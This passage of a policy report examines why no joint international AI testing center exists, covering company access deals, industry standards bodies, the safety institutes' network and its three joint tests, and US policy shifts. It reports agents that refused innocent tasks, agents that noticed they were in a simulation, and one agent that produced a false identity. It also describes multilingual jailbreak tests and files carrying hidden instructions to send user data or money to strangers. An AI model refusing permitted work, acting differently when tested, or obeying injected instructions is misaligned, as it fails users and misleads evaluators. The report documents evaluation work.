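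Companies have reasons to be wary of sharing access with a larger group of governments. The weights could be stolen, though remote querying reduces that risk. The version without safeguards is a more immediate worry, because anyone who can query it has a more dangerous tool than any customer does. The list of ways to break the safeguards would also help attackers until the developer fixed the flaws. Each additional government means more people with access to both, and more parliaments and courts that might demand disclosure. A developer can judge whether one institute keeps its secrets much more easily than it can judge ten, and a joint center's rules might give it no say over new members.

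A few governments also have more of the relevant expertise than most others. Microsoft explained its two agreements by arguing that testing for national security risks depends on knowledge "uniquely held" by institutions such as CAISI and UK AISI and the agencies they work with. Microsoft had reason to be courteous to new partners, but the claim is plausible, since the testers' advantage over the company's own staff lies largely in knowing what real attackers do. The United States can also regulate these companies, and Britain's memoranda link testing to the prospect of public-sector business, while an international testing center could offer developers only tests.

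Politico's sources said in 2024 that company insiders were also uneasy about giving Britain privileged access because other countries might then demand the same. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His complaint could support the case for a joint testing center, which could spare developers separate requests from many governments, but his own solution was to deal mainly with Washington.

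The burden he described is real. A developer that releases four major models a year and lets ten institutes test each one would have to support 40 rounds of testing, answer 40 sets of findings, and manage ten groups of people with access to unreleased models. The late 2024 tests suggest that institutes can share a testing period, which saves time but does not reduce the number of people with access.

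Several developers have backed schemes that would reduce the burden of testing. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports Appia, an effort to develop shared assessment standards that would let national and international institutions "trust each other's work". This is close to the "test once" idea, but through mutual recognition rather than a joint center. Microsoft promised to work with other institutes through the Network and to support tests that work across languages. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes the "Paris call for AI safety and security", in which ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, joined six governments and agreed to permit some independent testing. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed, and the signatories have not yet made clear how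 it would be enforced.

OpenAI makes the argument for a single tester more strongly when it writes about American law. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead testing because the work needs expertise, resources and access that no individual state can fully match. The same could be said of most countries, but OpenAI has not extended the argument to them, and wants a stronger CAISI. Its main concern seems to be delay. *Keeping America out in front on AI* asks for a predictable review that leads to timely release instead of an "unpredictable bottleneck".

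### A single tester, led by the United States

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three developers each published a design for oversight, which gave better evidence of what developers want. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that all three wanted independent testers to examine frontier models before release, and a single body to set standards and certify compliance. They disagreed about who should run that body. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day. Altman wanted an American-led international forum, modelled on the IAEA, that would certify both countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply.

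Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, published the most detailed plan for testing on 14 July. He had worked on it for months and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), had shown it to virtually every major AI lab. He decided to publish after concern about the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. Google DeepMind had access agreements in both London and Washington, and Hassabis said it was already discussing its new models with governments and the institutes. But he said that doing so "in an ad hoc fashion" was not sustainable, which amounted to describing such agreements as temporary.

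In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and most of its money would come from industry. The body would choose and regularly update a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were proven, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would begin with tests designed in consultation with developers and later write secret ones, so that companies could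 not train their models to pass them. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security, and it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis's plan came closer to a joint testing center than anything a government had agreed to. The proposed body would have its own staff and computing power, and eventually a legal right to test every frontier model sold in the United States, the world's largest AI market. Other governments would have no seats on its board, no share of the costs and no right to its results, although headlines called it a "global" watchdog. Hassabis hoped it would be a starting point for shared international standards, but did not say how. ITPro questioned why foreign companies would submit to American approval, and found access to the American market to be the plan's only incentive.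 It also noted that China had just called for a global AI organization open to every country.

The other weakness is funding, because the companies whose models the body tests could influence it by threatening its budget, unless federal oversight included control of the fees. But the funding would also solve the problem that left CAISI with so few staff, and leading experts might join a body that could pay them properly.

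### A body that the companies would run

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began work on an AI safety standards body almost at once. Their working group began meeting in July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. Altman said the leading labs should create such a body even without the American government's support. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), which traces the idea to Hassabis's proposal.

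Most details reported since then come from unnamed sources. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gave its provisional name and cautioned that its enforcement powers were still undefined.

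The companies wanted more federal oversight than Washington would give them. The fullest account is 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese financial news report. It describes a draft executive order to create a public-private regulator, which stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. Their request for oversight counts against the idea that AI companies as a group keep governments out, although opposition from other companies was enough to stop the plan.

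The planned authority would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should fulfil their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted further testing beyond CAISI's, but nobody had settled how to divide the work. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to join the first round, and critics feared that the authority would become a barrier to smaller competitors. The reported candidates for scientific adviser included Paul Christiano, the former adviser to Britain's taskforce, although the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list.

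CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories of a voluntary White House accord, including the authority's three founders, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Some companies have also pledged to embed outside evaluators. In both cases the company chooses the auditor or evaluator. The consortium that Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed was meant to prevent this.

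The plan weakens one common explanation for separate agreements, that developers cannot give a shared body access to their trade secrets. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are direct competitors, yet they are considering a common body that might test all their models. If the authority does run tests, they will have accepted a shared tester that they control. If it only writes standards, trade secrets may still be an obstacle. In either case, the companies seem to care more about choosing who tests them than about dealing with governments one by one, and a center owned by ten states would take that choice away. No foreign government has a reported role in the authority.

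## The international network and its three joint tests

The national institutes also began organising among themselves in 2024, while OpenAI and Anthropic were signing access agreements with Britain and the United States. On 21 May, governments at the AI summit in Seoul released a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Six months later, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States met in San Francisco to launch the Network. The same ten were still its members in July 2026. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, is not a member.

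The founding text is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), about 500 words long. The institutes' leaders issued it, not heads of government or foreign ministers, so the Network looks like an arrangement between agencies rather than a legal entity. The members called the Network a forum for technical expertise and listed four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Each item begins with "We plan" and includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

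The statement sets no budget, creates no secretariat and imposes no binding duties on members. It does not mention shared access to models. The members wrote that their work on testing "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from their own evaluations, so an institute that learned something alarming about an unreleased model was free not to share it. The San Francisco meeting did bring more than $11 million, but for research into AI-generated content, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024).

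The Network's administration has stayed light since then. In December 2025, when the members also changed the Network's name, Britain became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members meet alongside other events, such as AI summits and machine learning conferences. A forum like this takes little to join, and a member that loses interest can stop attending.

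The Network's most substantial shared work has been three joint testing exercises. They are the best public evidence of what happens when several governments try to test the same model, and therefore of the problems a joint center would have faced.

### The pilot: one model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B to learn about the process of testing together. Anyone can download the weights of this large Meta model, so the institutes needed no company's permission. They used three public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring method): GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether the model invents answers; and MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. None of the three measures dangerous capabilities. The International Network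 of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably too easy to separate good models from one another.

All three institutes ran the mathematics and reading tests, and their experts met every week. The scores still came out differently.

| Institute | School mathematics (% correct) | Reading (F1 score, out of 100) | Prompting on the reading test |
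|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The gap in mathematics arose because the institutes had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning, and their software extracted its final answer in different ways. A model that solves a problem but reaches the limit before answering, or writes the answer in an unexpected format, gets no credit. After the three teams exchanged code and read one another's transcripts, Singapore's score rose by more than six points and almost matched the American one.

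The gap in reading scores came from differences in method, not from an error that anyone could correct. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions for this test, while the other two teams had asked more simply. The American F1 score, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, was 9.4 points above the British one. Each team's stated margin of error was less than half a point, but those margins cover only chance variation within one team's method, not differences between methods.

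If governments had agreed to act on any model that scored above, say, 80, only the American institute would have flagged this one. All three institutes would have been right about what they measured, since the American score is closer to the model's best performance and the others are closer to what a casual user gets. For dangerous capabilities, the best performance usually matters more, because a determined attacker will also spend time on the prompt.

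Only the American institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but this may be partly because the institute had given it worked examples only in English. The members concluded that they needed native speakers, which led to the next exercise.

### Ten languages and an unreliable marker

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes released the results of that exercise at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on languages, which Singapore and Japan led, in much more detail.

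The members wanted to know whether the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests in English also work in other languages. They started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. They translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though they completed only part of the set for some languages. Singapore's institute then ran the prompts on two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese tests, each on its own systems, to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

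Another language model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and then people from the members' institutes marked the answers again in the languages they knew. By the human marks, the two tested models gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. They generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and every language stayed within about 10 to 15 points of it. They did worst on jailbreaking, where at least one model's rate of acceptable answers fell to around 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, surprisingly, English did worse than some other languages.

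Vij and colleagues named the two models but did not reveal which model got which score, so even with public models the Network chose not to publish a comparison that might embarrass a developer. A joint center that reported to ten governments would be tempted to withhold such comparisons far more often.

The automated marker was cheap and fast, which made it attractive for testing at this scale, but it disagreed with the human markers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Often the model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the automated marker had passed the answer because of the warning. In one case, the automated marker accepted an answer that the human marker did not. A user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it would do for a DNA test. The model advised consulting a lawyer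 but also explained what condition the hair had to be in.

The humans were not a perfect standard either, because some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and most languages had few people to check one another. Some disagreements came from differences in law or local circumstances rather than error. Canada's institute was responsible for Cantonese and judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. It found that a prompt about the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A joint center would have to decide whose law defines a harmful request. That choice hardly matters for help with a nerve agent, but it matters for privacy, copyright and many ordinary crimes.

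Britain led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. Its institute ran Mistral Large ten times on each Cybench task and on each of 13,000 prompts that France had developed for internal use. Japan and South Korea translated hacking tasks to see whether the language of the prompt affected the model's skill. The Network's report contains no success rates for any of these tests. The members said that agreeing on prompts and software at the start, which they had not done in the pilot, made reviewing the results faster.

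### Agents, and a harder marking problem

By the summer of 2025, the members had moved on to AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks in several steps. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, reported that Singapore led one strand of the work, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on hacking.

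In Singapore's strand, two models acted as agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each language. This time the report identified the models only by letter. Model A was large and had closed weights, while Model B was smaller and had weights that anyone could download. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. Other requests were innocent but vague or risky, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated.

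Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average and Model B passed 23%. The best combinations of model and risk reached only 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise on languages. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop is only suggestive. The pass rate also combines safety and competence, so an incompetent agent would look more dangerous than it was. Agents failed if they refused an innocent task or couldn't work the tools, and in English they failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

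With 156 tasks and a pass rate near one half, chance alone can move a result by about eight percentage points in either direction, so Seah and colleagues gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures. Singapore ran each combination of language and model once, although Vij and colleagues had recommended several runs after the previous exercise. The members did apply other lessons from their earlier experience. They used two automated markers instead of one, and kept the automated verdicts out of the human markers' main worksheet to avoid influencing them.

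The automated markers did worse than before. Depending on the language, the better one disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. If every disagreement went in the same direction, a 36% disagreement would move a model's pass rate by 36 points, more than the 23 points separating Model A from Model B. Some disagreements cancel out, but many do not, because the markers were usually too lenient. One marker identified that an agent had started on a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. Another problem was that some agents detected that they were in a simulation. One produced a false identity for a US Social Security number application while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly.

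The human markers also disagreed at times about whether a task was malicious, for example whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some markers gave doubtful cases a pass or a fail anyway, and others set them aside as impossible to judge.

Two institutes ran side experiments that a single team might have skipped. France noticed that the instructions asked the automated marker to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, so it wrote a simpler version. South Korea varied the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models usually passed more often. It could not explain one exception in the fraud tasks, but suspected that the marker was part of the cause.

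### Which settings matter

Britain's strand on hacking was the most systematic attempt to find out why results differ. The British, Australian and EU teams ran two models with downloadable weights on Cybench's 40 tasks and on 79 easier ones from the InterCode benchmark. They started with identical settings, then changed the temperature, how much text the model could process before being cut off, the wording of the instructions, and the available tools, one at a time.

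Most of these changes made little difference. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing individual tools had a significant effect. Doubling the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) barely helped. One model had reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was using up tokens without making progress. Higher temperatures hurt that model but not the other, so testing both at a single standard temperature would not have allowed a fair comparison. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect, with both models doing much worse on Cybench than on InterCode.

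This result is compatible with the pilot, even though prompting made a large difference there. The American team in the pilot had tailored its prompt to one particular test, while the changes in the hacking strand were general, such as telling the agent to reason step by step. Together, the two results suggest that an evaluator can spend less effort standardising every setting and more on choosing the tasks and getting the best out of the model.

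The hacking strand also showed how misleading a single attempt can be. Each model tried each task ten times. One model solved 57% of the InterCode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and the other model did so on 49%. On those tasks, the result of a single attempt would have depended on luck. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and hardly at all after that, so five would have been enough. The finding is modest but very useful, because every institute can halve the number of attempts in such a test, and no government had to give up any secrets to obtain it.

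### Who ran the tests

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to code each member's role in each exercise. Singapore and Britain have a recorded role in all three exercises, and every other member has a recorded role in two. The table groups the members by role.

| Part played | Members | Exercises in which they led or designed something new |
|---|---|---|
| Led and ran models every time | Britain, Singapore | Three each |
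| Led once and ran models once | Japan, United States | One each |
| Ran models but never led | Australia (twice); the EU AI Office, France and South Korea (once each) | Australia and France two, South Korea one, the EU AI Office none |
| No documented model runs | Canada, Kenya | Kenya one, Canada none |

The lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew between the two later exercises. In 2025 its institute marked answers in Kiswahili, then wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, which brought risks that matter in Kenya into the tests. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, using its own scoring rules. The automated markers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan institute, which was best placed to spot their mistakes in Kiswahili, had the least control over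 them.

Canada is a rich country and has no documented model runs either, so money cannot be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of the others, and that Canada and Kenya may have chosen to specialise. Sources also disagree about who led the agent exercise. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, names Japan as a third leader, while Adan and colleagues coded Japan as a contributor that ran no models.

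The United States did not take part in the agent exercise, but the British strand ran Cybench with software that CAISI, the US institute, had written and published. An institute can therefore contribute to joint work by publishing its tools, even if it does not attend.

For most members, the exercises already worked much like a joint center, with one or two teams running the models and the rest supplying tasks, translations and judgement. But the contributing members had no vote on what to test and no continuing right to use the equipment afterwards. Adan and colleagues suggest a cheaper remedy, giving each participant in a joint exercise direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work. That would help Kenya with the next exercise, but it would still have no documented computing power of its own between exercises.

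### What the members agree on

After the agent exercise, the Network wrote down what its members had learned. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement from the members' meeting in San Diego. Most are standard scientific practice: an evaluation needs a clear objective, others should be able to repeat it, the report should state the uncertainty, and testers should consider different languages. The open questions included a basic one for a body that tests for dangerous capabilities, which was whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm.

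The fuller document followed in July 2026 under the Network's new initials, as NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that software marks automatically, and advises testers on choosing among existing benchmarks and running them properly. Several recommendations answer problems from the exercises directly:

- Testers should keep the questions they use to improve their prompts separate from the questions whose results they report. A rough split is 70–80% for improving and 20–30% for reporting.
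- They should check an automated marker against human judgements on a representative sample.
- They should run each item several times, and start with small runs to catch faults before paying for a full one.
- They should record the settings, the software version and the full transcripts, so that others can trace a difference to its cause.

The members also settled, as far as they could, the pilot's disagreement about how to interpret scores. They agreed that testers should always mark different models' answers by the same criteria. Whether all models should get the same prompt depends on the aim, because testers who want to know what a model can do at its best have to adapt the prompt to it. The British and American teams had measured different things, and the document tells testers to decide which to measure before they begin.

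The document does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, specialists' assessments of expert-level skill, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people with a task more than, say, an internet search does. Those studies are close to the kind of trial Righetti wanted for bioweapons. The exclusions therefore cover almost everything a government needs to judge whether a model is dangerous. The members gave reasons for some of them, pointing to fuller guidance elsewhere on agents, and said they might cover these areas later.

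In San Francisco, the members had planned to work on shared ways of interpreting tests, but twenty months later interpretation was expressly out of scope. The Americans had a lot of influence on the document, which builds on a draft guide by NIST, their standards agency. NIST had already remarked in February that the emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. This may only mean that the Americans had done the work first. According to Australia's Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guide is for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, so the institutes are not its main intended readers.

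Individual members took up some of the open questions in their own signed essays, which do not bind the other institutes. France's institute advised testers with little money to start by asking which decision a result could change. Canada's institute argued for stating methods and aims openly in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry department (ISED). It would still withhold datasets on weapons and hacking and details of successful jailbreaks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use finished applications, while most research has tested bare models.

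### Does immature science argue against a center?

The argument from immature science is that a joint center would have no settled work to do and would lock in bad methods too early. The exercises give this some support. In the pilot, an error in Singapore's run of the mathematics test came to light because two other teams got higher scores. If Singapore's team had run the test alone, the Network would have reported 89.9% and nobody would have had a reason to look for the error. The American and British tests of Claude and o1 in the same months also ranked the models differently, but this was because they used different tasks.

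Testing methods also become outdated quickly. The pilot's mathematics and reading tests were probably already too easy when the institutes chose them in the autumn of 2024. Once national rules or company agreements rely on a joint center's scores, replacing a test is harder, because the new scores can't be compared with the old ones and members who like the old results will resist. Ten governments might also take a long time to agree that their test had stopped working.

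But a center can have more than one team. CERN's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, use different detectors and separate groups of physicists to study the same kind of collisions, so that each can check the other. The pilot's fault was found through a second and a third attempt, which didn't have to come from different governments. Unlike two teams in one building, separate governments bring different laws, languages and ideas of harm, as the Canadian markers showed. These differences are a good reason to keep national experts involved in a center's work on privacy or crime, but they matter much less for hacking, where a task is either solved or not.

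The Network probably doesn't avoid the danger of fixing methods too early, either. After the pilot, its members aligned their prompts and software to save time. In the language exercise, Singapore ran all the main tests, wrote the marking guide and led the analysis, and only Australia and Japan repeated any of the tests. The two testing tools the July document gives as examples, Inspect and Moonshot, come from Britain and Singapore. The members have thus accepted much of the standardisation that people fear from a center, without a permanent staff whose job is to question it.

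The case for a joint center is that it would improve the methods faster. In the pilot, the scores converged when the teams opened their code and transcripts to one another, which colleagues in a single laboratory could do at any time. The recurring shortcomings came mostly from a lack of time and people. Tests were run only once, there were too few markers, many more than 156 tasks would have been better, and no one had fully checked the translated tools. Institutes with their own national work will always find it hard to spare people for joint testing. Adan and colleagues found no new joint exercise published between July 2025 and October 2026, while agents, the subject of the last one, became much more capable.

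A joint center would not have solved every problem. Nobody knows how to tell reliably whether a model has noticed that it is being tested if its output doesn't mention it. The members list this as an open research question, and more staff might or might not solve it. Some of the disagreements over grading are about values, and no amount of funding would resolve them. The joint tests also did not cover the most sensitive questions, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, so they cannot show how ten governments would handle results on those questions.

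Still, the members have consistently treated immature methods as a reason to work together. They founded the Network to advance the science and later refocused it on measurement for the same purpose. If uncertainty justifies weekly calls, shared code and a joint guide, it does not seem to rule out a shared laboratory that does the same work full time. The objection that methods are immature is much stronger against a body that would certify models as safe.

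The science is no longer so immature for automated tests of models that anyone can use. The members now have an agreed procedure, common software and three rounds of experience with these tests. They could set up a small shared team now to run them on every major public model and send the results to all ten members. None has publicly proposed this. The agreement dates only from July 2026, so the lack of a proposal doesn't prove much yet, but whether one appears in the next year or two will be a fair test of the explanation. The members have chosen agents as their next subject. If guidance on agents takes as long as the first document did, counting from the San Francisco meeting, they will finish it in early 2028.

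## The change of United States policy in 2025

The Network held its founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, the same month Donald Trump won the presidential election. By the end of July 2025, his administration had revoked the previous administration's AI policy, refused to sign the declaration of an international summit, and given the American institute a new name and new instructions. Of the five explanations for why no joint center exists, United States policy is the easiest to check, because these decisions are dated and officials gave reasons for most of them.

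### The first weeks

On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI (White House, 2025). Three days later he signed his own order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to write an action plan within 180 days, to review everything federal agencies had done under Biden's order, and to have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy.

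Trump did not name the AI Safety Institute, but much of its work came from duties in Biden's order, so the review was likely to cover that work. Revoking the order did not close the institute. The Commerce Department had created it inside NIST, and no statute protected it, so the commerce secretary could keep, change or close it.

On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not about AI safety, which he recalled as the title of the conference "a couple of years ago" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* leads with his best-known line, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But according to The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, he added that this did not mean that all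 concerns about safety "go out the window".

He complained more sharply about foreign rules. He said the administration was troubled by reports that other governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America would not accept it. His examples were two EU laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on personal data, neither of which concerns testing frontier models. He also said that the United States did not want to "go it alone", as long as international rules fostered AI instead of strangling it. Taken at face value, his remarks rejected foreign regulation but left room for joint technical work. The two would have been difficult to separate in a joint testing center that included the EU, because the EU's AI Office can regulate as well as test.

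The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration. *France's AI Action Summit*, by CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed, including China, compared with 29 at Bletchley and 11 at Seoul. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The Americans declined to give their reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, but CSIS reports that they disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

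Vance's refusal to sign the statement was widely reported, but it did not directly set back a joint testing center, because the statement did not change how frontier models were tested. The signatories had agreed on a platform for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and more work on its environmental impact.

The French hosts, rather than Vance, had moved the summit away from safety. They had replaced the word "safety" in its title, invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, and used the event to announce investment commitments of more than €109 billion. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, listed a CERN for AI among the EU's plans to speed up the use of the technology. In early 2025, European leaders were keen to pool money to develop AI, but no one of comparable standing in Paris backed pooling it to test other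 people's models.

### A new name in London

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office.

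Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. This was mostly true, but in 2023 the institute had also planned to test for biased outputs, which Kyle now left to other parts of his department. The rest of the programme survived, including even the least conventional of the original concerns, that people might lose control of AI. Kyle (2025) reminded the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

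There is no sign that Washington asked for the change, although Britain had a motive to make it, since it was trying to stay on good terms with the Trump administration during a dispute over tariffs. The timing and the sentence about freedom of speech also raise suspicion, because Vance had just accused European regulators of censorship. But Downing Street said of the unsigned declaration, "This isn't about the US", and Kyle told the committee that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body.

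The consequences for joint testing were mixed. Kyle instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer had released the weights, and he promised to share the research with Britain's allies. But the institute would also work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the intelligence community. This extended earlier ties, since the director of GCHQ had advised the institute's predecessor in 2023. The more the institute's findings draw on secret material, the fewer governments can see them, and the Network includes countries, such as Kenya, with which Britain shares far less intelligence than with the United States.

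### From US AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Explaining the change in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that for too long people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This was an inaccurate description of the old institute, which had no power to regulate.

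The department set CAISI six tasks:

- Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
- Assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition.
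- Look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems.
- Develop and run tests with other agencies, including the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence community.
- Represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, and work to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

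CAISI continued the old institute's work on guidelines, company agreements and cooperation with other agencies. It put much more weight on scrutinizing foreign systems, and in September it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The last of its tasks matters most for a joint center, because an American official on the center's board would have had written orders to treat some of the other members, above all the EU, as a regulatory threat.

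| | US AISI in 2024 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST, in the Commerce Department | The same |
| Yearly funding | About $10 million | About $10 million |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements, later with five developers |
| Areas tested or named as priorities | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign systems |
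| International role | Hosted the Network's launch | Defends American interests against foreign regulation, and stays in the Network |

Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented it as keeping its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece carried by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The record supports MacKenzie on testing and Carvao on most of the rest. The Technology Policy Institute's claim that Washington "dismantled and repurposed" the institute is only half right, because Lutnick gave it a new purpose but left it in the same agency with the same kind of agreements.

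He announced no cuts to its small staff, and it evidently kept or hired enough people to continue testing, as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent showed. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo from around the middle of 2025, credits CAISI with consistently rigorous evaluations but describes its funding as precarious and roughly a tenth of the British institute's.

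The memo recommends that Congress fund an enlarged national body with 80 to 150 technical staff and a yearly budget of $67–155 million, at least six times CAISI's budget. Some of the work would require the full weights of unreleased models, which the memo proposes to hold at a site secure enough to withstand attempts at theft by foreign states. Even Americans who thought CAISI was far too small wanted to expand it with American money on American premises. The existing institute also cost only $10 million a year, so Washington would have saved almost nothing by sharing the cost with other governments.

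### The AI Action Plan

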